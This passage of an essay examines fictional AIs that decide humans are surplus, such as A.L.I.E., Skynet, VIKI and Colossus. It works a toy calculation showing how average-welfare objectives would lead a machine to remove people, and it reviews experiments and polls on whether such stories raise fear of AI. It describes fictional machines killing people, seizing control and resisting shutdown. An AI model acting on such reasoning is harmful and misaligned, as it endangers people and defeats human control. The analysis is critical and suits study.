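6. Therefore A.L.I.E. should kill 6.5 billion people.

The show states the command and the diagnosis of "too many people", and Malthus could have agreed with the diagnosis. The case for killing depends on leaving the dead out of the result. If A.L.I.E. had counted the lives of the people it meant to kill, the war would have made life worse for 6.5 billion of them, and a better diet for the survivors could not easily make up for that.

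Later dialogue, which Fandom summarises, suggests a slightly different goal. A.L.I.E. tells its creator, Becca, that the last time it warned her of a threat to human survival, she locked it away. On this reading, overpopulation endangers the species, and A.L.I.E. sacrifices most people to save humanity. This argument is more respectable, since many people would accept some deaths to prevent extinction, but it depends on a forecast that the show gives no reason to believe. It also holds only if no remedy that kills fewer people would work.

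The plan fails by either standard. The missiles kill about two-thirds more people than intended, leave the planet radioactive and nearly wipe out humanity. A.L.I.E. misjudges both the consequences of a nuclear war and what Becca meant. The episodes in which Becca confronts it are titled "Perverse Instantiation", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) for satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that violates its author's intentions.

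### Skynet and VIKI

Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, kills far more people than Smith does but has no theory about how many there should be. In *Terminator 2* (1991), when its operators try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. It assumes people will keep trying to switch it off, so a single technician with access to the switch would be a problem for it, but a billion people who couldn't reach the switch would not.

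VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), starts from a complaint much like Smith's, that people wage wars and poison the Earth. But its goal comes from Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to let humans come to harm, so it decides to protect people from themselves. Its robots impose a curfew and order everyone indoors. VIKI accepts that some people will die, because it has stretched a law about individuals to cover humanity as a whole. Unlike Smith, it never concludes that there should be fewer people, only that they need supervision.

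### An illustration with 1,000 units

A hypothetical calculation can show how much depends on the goal. A hundred people share a fixed supply of 1,000 units of everything they need, or 10 units each. A machine has the task of making their lives better, and its makers have left it free to change the number of people.

Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units and the machine's objective is to maximise the average share. With *N* people, the average is 1,000/*N*, which rises with each person removed. Fifty people would have 20 units each, and ten would have 100. The average is highest when one person has all 1,000 units, so the machine removes the other 99. It doesn't remove the last person because an average over zero people is undefined.

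If each of the hundred people produces 10 of the 1,000 units, removing half the people also removes half the supply, and the survivors still have 10 units each. Removing a person raises the average share only if that person adds less than that share to the supply. Smith's comparison of humans to a virus makes the stronger assumption that they add nothing, and his speech would make no sense about a species that planted as much as it ate.

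People can also make one another more productive by specialising and sharing ideas. If total production were *N*²/10, a hundred people would still have 10 units each, but fifty would have only 5. A machine that believed this would try to increase the population, even though its objective would still be to maximise the average.

Going back to the fixed supply, suppose that the machine maximises total welfare instead of the average. Adding up the shares won't do, since they always come to 1,000. But an extra unit matters more to somebody with very little than to somebody with plenty, and economists often represent this with a logarithm. If each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their share, then doubling a share adds the same amount of welfare whether the person started with 1 unit or with 100. The total is

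*N* × ln(1,000/*N*).

The total is about 230 for the original hundred people and about 7 for one person with everything. It is greatest when *N* is 1,000 divided by *e*, or about 368, and the total is then also about 368. So a machine that maximizes the total adds 268 people, and everyone's share falls from 10 units to about 2.7.

| Supply | What the machine maximises | Best number of people | Share each |
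|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 | Average share | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 from each person | Average share | Any number | 10 |
| Fixed at 1,000 | Sum of ln(share) | About 368 | About 2.7 |

These objectives are simplified versions of two positions in moral philosophy. Averagists judge a population by its members' average welfare, and totalists by the sum of everyone's welfare. A well-known objection to the average view is that it implies one very happy person can be better than a crowd of slightly less happy people. The total view faces an equally familiar objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that is flourishing.

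Maximizing the total does not reliably protect them either. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the formula assumes that a life with 1 unit is neutral, neither good nor bad. If a person needs 5 units to reach that neutral level, the total becomes *N* × ln(200/*N*) and the best number drops to about 74, so the machine would remove 26 of the hundred people. It would add people if the neutral level were below roughly 3.7 units and remove them if it were above, so whoever sets that level decides which it does.

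Neither objective counts killing as a wrong. Each scores only how many people exist at the end and what they have, so the score is the same whether the missing 99 were killed or never born. If a designer forbade killing outright, the machine might instead discourage births and wait for people to die, which would also be alarming, though it would not be murder.

A designer could also have the machine average the shares over the original hundred people, counting the dead as having zero. One survivor with 1,000 units and 99 dead people would still average 10, so the cull would not raise the average, even with a fixed supply and people who produce nothing. A.L.I.E. would have had to calculate this way to notice the flaw in its plan.

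### What intelligence adds

Stories of this kind use the machine's intelligence to give its verdict authority. Forbin reports that Colossus and Guardian have advanced science by hundreds of years in seconds. Sci-fi Interfaces observes that the film mostly describes this brilliance without showing it, and that the audience has little else to go on when judging whether the computer's methods are sound. Viewers who accept this brilliance may assume that a machine so good at physics must also have discovered something true about people.

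Intelligence can correct factual mistakes. A more intelligent Smith would know about the reindeer, and a more intelligent A.L.I.E. would expect radiation to ruin the survivors' lives, so either might change its conclusion. But a better understanding of physics would not help Colossus decide whether peace is worth a dictatorship. Nor is it a factual mistake to prefer the average over the total, and a machine that maximises the average with a fixed supply is reasoning correctly when it concludes that there should be only one person.

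Some philosophers would reply that there are moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that killing people is wrong. It might, but its builders would still have to make it act on the discovery, and Lem's council had asked for a machine with no feelings to interfere with its logic. A faster machine with the same instructions would still have produced the discs, only sooner.

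## Do such stories make people more afraid of AI?

A story can frighten people even if its machine argues badly, as most of these machines do. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons, noticed that the *Terminator* films kept coming up in debates about them. The website of ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him wondering whether people would fear such weapons "if science fiction had not primed us with visions of killer robots" (ICDS, 2018).

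Many specialists assume that fiction makes people more afraid of AI. The experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarising opinion about AI and distracting the public from what the technology can do now. This opinion about the public needs testing.

Ideally, a researcher would compare people who grew up with these stories to similar people who had never come across them, but the second group would be hard to find. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Those 19 per cent probably differ from everyone else in age and taste, and many of them will know the plots anyway.

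Experimenters therefore take people who have already absorbed plenty of science fiction, expose some of them to one more film, clip or reminder, and compare their answers with everyone else's. They choose who gets the extra exposure at random, so the groups should be alike in other ways, including how fearful they were to begin with. If the groups then differ by more than chance would easily produce (a "statistically significant" difference), the exposure is probably the cause. This method can measure the effect of one more exposure, but not of a lifetime of films.

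### Reminders of killer robots

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a person making each decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using pop culture to scare the public. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested that accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They published the results in 2018 and describe them on the politics site Good Authority.

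The survey tested whether people's attitudes changed when the question called the weapons "killer robots". Respondents also received a list of hit films and series, several featuring killer robots, and reported which they had seen. Half answered the film questions before giving their views on the weapons, and half answered them afterwards. Putting the film questions first is a form of priming, which means bringing a subject to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes.

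Neither the label nor the priming made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whichever label she used. She concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had, although the label did seem to affect press coverage.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction, by contrast, were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. The researchers didn't assign people to watch science fiction, so the fans' greater opposition may only reflect the sort of person who watches it. But the researchers did control the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first looks like a real effect of the reminder. That effect appeared only among the keenest fans, and it needs to be replicated,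 because a researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them by luck.

The survey found no general effect, which makes a large one unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, a difference of less than about six percentage points would look like chance on a question that divides opinion evenly. The prompt was also weak, because ticking a box next to *The Terminator* is much less absorbing than watching it, and anyone who reads a question about weapons that kill without human orders may think of the film without a prompt.

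The respondents also explained their views in their own words, and few mentioned science fiction. They mostly gave moral and tactical reasons for not leaving decisions about killing to machines. Young and Carpenter think these reasons, rather than films or campaign language, explain most of the public's opposition.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Participants read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films, and others saw no picture. People who read the optimistic text supported AI more than those who read the pessimistic one, but the pictures by themselves did not change opinions.

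The combination of text and picture did affect support for AI, according to a summary in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). Support was lowest among people who had read the pessimistic text and seen a menacing machine such as Skynet or Ultron, and highest among those who had read the optimistic text and seen a friendly robot. A frightening image may therefore have most of its effect when it accompanies a frightening argument.

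### A whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had students watch one of two entire films from 2012. Some saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with slight dementia who befriends his service robot. The others saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists interview a man who has invented a time machine. The students found the films equally absorbing. They answered one questionnaire straight afterwards and another online about two weeks later. The researchers recruited 65 students and analysed the answers of 56, excluding those who already knew one of the films or skipped the second questionnaire.

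The students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a robot carer could do. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher, and 0.12 points higher after two weeks. Neither of these increases was close to statistically significant. In a group this small, the true effect on willingness could have been anywhere between a decrease of about a third of a point and an increase of about two-thirds.

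Even so, the article concludes that science fiction makes people more accepting of a technology. This conclusion rests on an indirect path with three links.

1. Watching the film raised the clarity of the students' idea of a robot carer by 1.00 point.
2. For each extra point of clarity, students felt that the robots fitted their own principles better, by 0.38 points.
3. For each extra point of fit, they were more willing to use a robot, by 0.79 points.

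Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30, which was statistically significant. But the researchers randomised only the first link, which film each student saw. The other two links are correlations among students, and a student who already liked robots could easily have scored high on both fit and willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of robots may also have put some students off, which would cancel the gain. Even if that happened, the film did not make the group as a whole more willing to use robots.

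A gentle film about a robot carer is also a poor substitute for stories about A.L.I.E. or Colossus. The researchers acknowledge that a story about technology as a dangerous product of human arrogance might have had more negative results.

Two experiments give some idea of how fiction might affect people's fear of AI. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than did people who read a leaflet about it. In the other, readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less when the story's setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary. If viewers also rely less on science fiction when they think about the real world, a film about extermination may affect them less than its subject matter would suggest.

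### *The Hunger Games* and political violence

Research unrelated to AI provides better evidence that dark fiction can change attitudes. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on stories about oppressive societies, with 272 adults recruited online and about 700 people of college age. Participants in the main groups read passages from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, in which a cruel elite rules and the downtrodden heroes rebel. In the first experiment, one group was given the similar *Divergent* series instead. A comparison group read and watched nothing.

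Everyone then rated actions against a government that people see as unjust, on a slider from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). The averages for *The Hunger Games* across all three experiments were as follows.

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
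| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story did not change opinions of peaceful disobedience, but it made the destructive and violent actions seem somewhat more acceptable. All four increases were statistically significant, though the test was fairly lenient because it looked only for a rise. In the third experiment, none of the five actions was rated significantly more acceptable than in the group given no story, so the pooled figures are more trustworthy than any claim that the effect appeared every time.

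Violent images alone do not seem to explain the change. In the second experiment, one additional comparison group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, and in the third, another followed real news reports about anti-government protests in Thailand. The researchers report on Good Authority that the action scenes caused no significant rise in support for violence and that the news had little effect.

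*The Hunger Games* did not appear to make audiences distrust politicians, which is another common worry about such fiction. Average trust was 39 out of 100 among people given the story and 37 among those given no story, a difference that chance could easily produce. Support for open political debate even rose slightly. It is therefore risky to guess a story's effect from how gloomy it is. *The Hunger Games* has a bleak setting, but its heroes fight back, and the audience may have picked up their solution rather than the gloom. A film about a murderous machine might similarly teach something other than fear of machines. In *I, Robot*, for instance, the hero defeats VIKI with a robot's help.

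Jones and Paris measured opinions about justified violence rather than fear, and they think it highly unlikely that fiction alone would make anyone take to the streets. Still, a short passage and a few film clips shifted a moral judgement by six or seven points out of a hundred, which suggests that people don't simply ignore what they know to be invented.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on stories about AI used news instead of fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits.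 A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 7 per cent of the scale's range, close to the effect of *The Hunger Games* on views of armed rebellion. The third experiment found a similar rise of 0.25 points. When the same experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if none were true, about three would have passed an ordinary significance test by chance.

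Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the experts' claim that stories of superintelligence distract the public from present problems, though their experiments could only partly test it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third, which had more participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the immediate harms than the catastrophic ones.

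These results apply only partly to films. Headlines are meant to describe the real world, so readers who trust them have reason to update their beliefs, whereas people don't watch *Colossus* to learn what real computers have done. The ratings also measure what people think AI could do, and someone can raise theirs by a quarter of a point without becoming afraid.

Talk of extinction may be a poor way to worry people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that people worry more readily about personal subjects such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death, struggle to picture exponential growth, and see nothing in extinction stories that relates to them personally. The researchers come from advocacy and campaign organisations that want to mobilise the public, so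 they have a practical interest in the result.

If they are right, the two halves of the surplus image might affect viewers differently. A machine that makes a viewer's job pointless could worry that viewer more than one that launches missiles. The message test did not use films, so this is a guess.

### What surveys of viewers can show

A survey is cheaper than an experiment and can cover years of viewing. Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked respondents how often they watched science fiction and whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it. They combined the three answers about AI into a five-point scale of support.

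Science fiction viewing did not predict support for AI in March after the researchers allowed for factors such as age, education, politics and news habits, nor did it predict how support changed by the autumn. Each step up in viewing frequency went with an increase in support of 0.02 points, which was smaller than the margin of error. Following technology news was more clearly associated with support, with an increase of 0.10 points per step.

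Watching more science fiction went with a more favourable change in opinion among people who followed a lot of technology news, but a less favourable one among people who talked about technology a lot. The researchers had predicted the first pattern because they expected mostly positive news coverage to help viewers remember the friendly machines in fiction. They had left the second as an open question. These patterns were weak, and all the combinations of viewing, news and talk together explained less than one per cent of the variation in opinion.

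The survey's respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about artificial intelligence. Eleven per cent named something from science fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 people named the *Terminator* films or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than those who did not, but people who described AI as dangerous or out of control were less supportive, by about a quarter of a point.

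A survey like this cannot establish cause because people choose what they watch. If fans of killer-robot films did turn out to be more afraid of AI, the films might have frightened them, or people who were already uneasy about AI might have sought the films out. A third factor, such as a gloomy outlook, might also lead people both to watch the films and to fear AI.

Because people choose which films to watch, a survey can miss a real effect as well as show a false one. If watching these films raised fear by five points on a hundred-point scale, but the people who chose them started out five points less afraid than everyone else, a survey would show the two groups equally afraid. Someone might then wrongly conclude that the films have no effect. Questioning the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps because it accounts for how afraid each person was at the start. Something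 besides the films could still have caused one group to change more than another.

Science fiction is also a broad category. A person who watches it every day might be watching the helpful android Data in *Star Trek*, Skynet in the *Terminator* films, or a series about wormholes with no AI in it. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also more likely to believe that image generators will take jobs. Fans may expect more from AI, both good and bad.

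Some researchers point instead to the resemblance between science fiction plots and people's fears. *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, cites earlier research in which people worried about losing control of robots and about robots replacing humans, and observes that these fears match typical science fiction. It also uses the term "Frankenstein syndrome" for the fear that robots will compete with people and either replace or dominate them. *R.U.R.* similarly combines human obsolescence with a robot uprising. But the same match would also appear if people's fears shaped the stories, since the easiest way for film-makers to frighten audiences is to choose something people already fear.

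### Imagining a future and expecting it

People can describe the end of the world in detail without expecting it to happen. Surveys often fail to separate what people imagine from what they expect, but Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, designed their interviews to do so. They spoke to 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none studying a technical subject. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected.

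Students easily imagined bad futures, which they drew from films. They described cities in flames, wars between people and robots, and machine dictatorships. About a third used a title as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would understand. One student, asked to picture a distant negative future, answered, "Like the Matrix!"

The recurring themes included people becoming "not needed anymore," uprising, dictatorship and alienation. One student compared such a future to *WALL-E*, the animated film in which humans lounge on a spaceship while machines do everything, and said that "we won't be useful anymore." Nobody in the film tries to get rid of the passengers. The student was frightened by obsolescence without an uprising, which Vonnegut had described in *Player Piano*.

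The students' good futures were much vaguer than their bad ones. They hoped for better hospitals and schools, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, and many of these futures resembled the present with more appliances added. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, though some said the good one was. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and attribute it to films, which supply ready-made plots for disaster but few for success.

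Films may not be the whole explanation. Disasters are generally easier to describe, and most people could say more about a house fire than about a pleasant evening at home. Several students pointed out that stories need conflict, so the same difficulty may partly explain why films show so few happy futures. The interviews had no comparison group who had grown up without these films, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

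Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it greatly exaggerated real problems. They expected milder versions of the problems in films, and those who thought the extreme versions possible usually put them 100 to 200 years away. Comfortable futures with helpful robots seemed more achievable to them.

Stories could still influence what people expect of AI. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, and machine uprisings come to mind very easily. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not think things would go that way. People might answer a quick survey question with their first thought, while an hour's interview gives them time to reconsider. Some of the fear that polls record could therefore be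 a first reaction that people would moderate if questioned further.

These plots may also reassure people because they are familiar. A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. Someone who hears a warning about losing control of an AI system and is reminded of an Arnold Schwarzenegger film might take the warning less seriously. An experiment that reports only the average change in fear would miss this if the films frightened some viewers and reassured others.

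By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar systems, and films had become less important to how they thought about AI. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether automated decisions are fair. Some thought that a fluent chatbot made the films more believable, while others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the films were. The comparison suggests that using AI reduces the influence of fiction, but it does not prove this, because the two rounds involved different students and other things besides ChatGPT had changed between them.

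These findings come from only 60 young, educated city-dwellers, 45 of whom said they did not like science fiction. Older people, or people who work with computers, might picture the future differently.

### Why viewers are poor judges of influence

All but eight of the Budapest students said that science fiction had influenced how they thought about AI. If their answers were accurate, they would almost be enough to show that films had influenced them.

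People can't know whether a film changed their minds, because they can't know what they would have thought without it. Most have heard that films shape opinion, so when an interviewer raises the subject, it seems reasonable to say they were influenced. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." He may be right, since the plot circulates in jokes, memes and conversation, but he may also be repeating a common belief about how *Terminator* affects people.

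Students' denials that science fiction had influenced them are no more reliable. Of the eight who denied it, seven brought up science fiction unprompted during the interview. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that such people may still draw on it. But mentioning a film is not the same as believing it, or even getting an idea from it. A person might use *The Matrix* as a convenient name for a world in which machines control people, even if their fear of such a world came from somewhere else. In British focus groups that Vicsek and Pinter cite, people discussing new technologies used fiction more as an illustration than as a source of facts.

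Surveys that ask where people get their information have the same weakness, and they often group different sources together. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a poll in which 58 per cent of respondents said they learned about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines fiction such as *The Terminator* with social media posts about real products.

How people behave during an interview is somewhat better evidence than what they say about themselves. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, and the researchers could compare how fully each student described the good and bad futures. This shows that people use films, among other things, to think about AI, but it doesn't show whether they would be less afraid without them.

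### The missing experiment

None of these experiments used a story in which a machine decides that people are surplus, and no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of that idea. Skynet is the machine that researchers and respondents mention most, and it kills because people try to switch it off. Evidence about reminders of *The Terminator* therefore concerns murderous machines in general. It cannot show whether a machine that kills because it thinks there are too many people is more frightening than one that kills in self-defence, or whether viewers notice the motive at all once the attack begins.

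Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could make several versions of one short film that differed only in a few lines of dialogue. In one version the machine would kill because it had calculated that there were too many people, in another because people no longer served any purpose, and in another to stop its operators from shutting it down. A further group would watch an unrelated film of the same length. Comparing these versions with the unrelated film would measure the effect of showing a killer machine, and comparing them with one another would show whether its reason for killing mattered.

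The questionnaire would need to cover what viewers could imagine, what they expected and how afraid they were, and viewers would need to answer it again some weeks later. It should also cover what they feared, because a viewer who has watched a machine make calculations about human lives might become more worried about automated decisions in hospitals while remaining unconcerned about extermination.

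The main practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. Changing a few lines of dialogue would probably have a smaller effect than showing people a film instead of nothing, and halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Jones and Paris had 550 people in their pooled comparison, where the effects were about six or seven points. Detecting an effect half that size equally well would take about 2,200 people for each comparison between two versions, which is well within what Hoes and Gilardi managed with headlines. Participants would still have heard of Skynet before the experiment, so even a very good one could not answer Scharre's question about what people would fear if nobody had made the *Terminator* films.

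## What do people say they fear from AI?

Opinion polls record what people say they fear now, though they can't answer Scharre's question either. In 2021, 37 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, that the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the figure was 50 per cent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that it had reached 52 per cent in Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

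Most of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the following summer, when it went from 38 to 52 per cent. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew had dropped that description by December 2022, so the change of wording didn't cause the jump. Since 2023 the total has barely moved, while concern has risen from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fallen from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64.

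A respondent who chooses "more concerned than excited" in Pew's poll might be thinking of missiles, a lost job or a grandchild who talks only to a chatbot, and the question doesn't distinguish between these concerns. Stories about surplus people often combine the fears of being killed, being replaced at work and counting for less, but pollsters can ask about each fear separately.

### Being killed

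Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The poll followed several security incidents in the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

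A poll from before the incidents gives a much lower figure. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The difference between the two polls does not establish that the incidents nearly tripled the fear of extinction, because Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that could happen, while The Argument asked whether it was likely. A fairer comparison uses a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the summer. In March, 55 per cent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In September the figure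 was 53 per cent. These results show no general rise in alarm, though a question about daily life could miss a new fear of extinction.

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so.

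### Being replaced at work

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect it to destroy humanity. In its June 2026 survey, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent said fewer, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and 5 per cent said more.

Other American polls get similar results with different wording:

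- In March 2026, 70 per cent told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would decrease the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025.
- In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 64 per cent expected advances in AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the country.
- Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of 1,690 adults, surveyed on 18 and 19 June, agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities.

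These are predictions, and a person can predict job losses without being personally afraid. People are less worried about themselves than about the country. Only 41 per cent of employed people in YouGov's survey expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry. Thirty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned that it would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay.

Quinnipiac found the same gap when it asked how concerned people were that AI "may make your job obsolete." Thirty per cent of employed people were concerned, up from 21 per cent a year earlier, according to the technology site TechSpot. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

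Americans consider controlling AI and protecting jobs about equally important. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers.

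### Counting for less

A person can be safe and employed and still feel that people matter less than they used to. Pollsters rarely ask about this directly, so the evidence is indirect. Seventy-two per cent of Verasight's respondents agreed that AI threatens human connection. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 64.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Blurring that line might lower the value of people, or it might raise the status of machines without affecting that of people.

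Survey questions about machines in authority come closer to the fear of being judged surplus by one. TechSpot reports that 80 per cent of Americans would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. In YouGov's survey, 64 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Only 10 per cent thought it was better than professionals at complex ethical decisions, and 13 per cent expected it to be better in ten years.

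None of these polls included a question about whether an AI system would judge people surplus. Quinnipiac's question about survival doesn't specify the machine's motive, and Pew's question about jobs doesn't mention what happens to the people who lose them. Someone worried about both has not said that a machine would kill people because they no longer had work.

An older British survey did ask about both halves of the image. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a nationally representative sample about the eight hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's classification. Respondents were most familiar with the ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer, produced more excitement than concern. The same factory robot can make life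 easier and make workers obsolete, so people's feelings about automation depend partly on which effect the question mentions.

### Fear of revolt and fear of replacement

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, measured both fears in the same people. The two researchers, from Sakarya University in Türkiye, surveyed 1,151 adults online and on paper between July and October 2024. Participants rated 63 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements formed nine scales, two of which measure confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI rather than anxiety.

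Fear of a machine revolt averaged 3.03 and anxiety about job replacement averaged 2.88. Both are close to the midpoint of 3, but answers about revolt varied more. The sample is large enough that the 0.15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This ranking doesn't show that people fear revolt more than job losses. One statement about revolt is that AI "may one day act against human control", while one about jobs is that AI technologies "will lead to widespread job losses". It is easier to agree that something may happen one day than that it will happen widely. If the researchers had asked whether AI will revolt and whether some people may one day lose their jobs to it, the order might well have been reversed.

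The correlation between the two scales is more informative because it doesn't depend on which has the higher average. It was 0.417, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who scored high on one fear tended to score high on the other, but each score accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the other (0.417 squared). Many people must have had one fear without much of the other, as one would expect if obsolescence and uprising are separate ideas that stories happen to combine.

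The participants were volunteers, many recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the averages may not represent any country's population. The study also can't show which fear contributes more to people's general anxiety about AI, because Uğur and Dursun included job anxiety in their final statistical model but left out fear of revolt.

### How the wording changes the answer

Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, published on a psychology news site in March 2026, describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and "I worry that AI is very bad". Other polls at the time were finding widespread concern.

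The article was new, but its data were collected in June 2023. The age of the data doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because in Pew's survey only weeks later, 52 per cent were already more concerned than excited about AI. The sample may explain some of it. Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and in this study people who knew more about technology were more positive about AI. The researchers had also asked one randomly chosen group to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering.

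Comparing the questions resolves most of the contradiction. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and will otherwise be quite useful could honestly give all of these answers.

| Question | This person's likely answer | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? (September 2026) | Yes | 73% concerned |
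| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? (May–June 2026) | No | 27% said it was likely |
| Do you agree that "I worry that AI is very bad"? (June 2023) | No | Most disagreed |

The level of fear shown in the table can seem to rise and fall even if no respondent changes their mind. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is alarming but small, and a person can take that risk seriously without thinking that AI is very bad.

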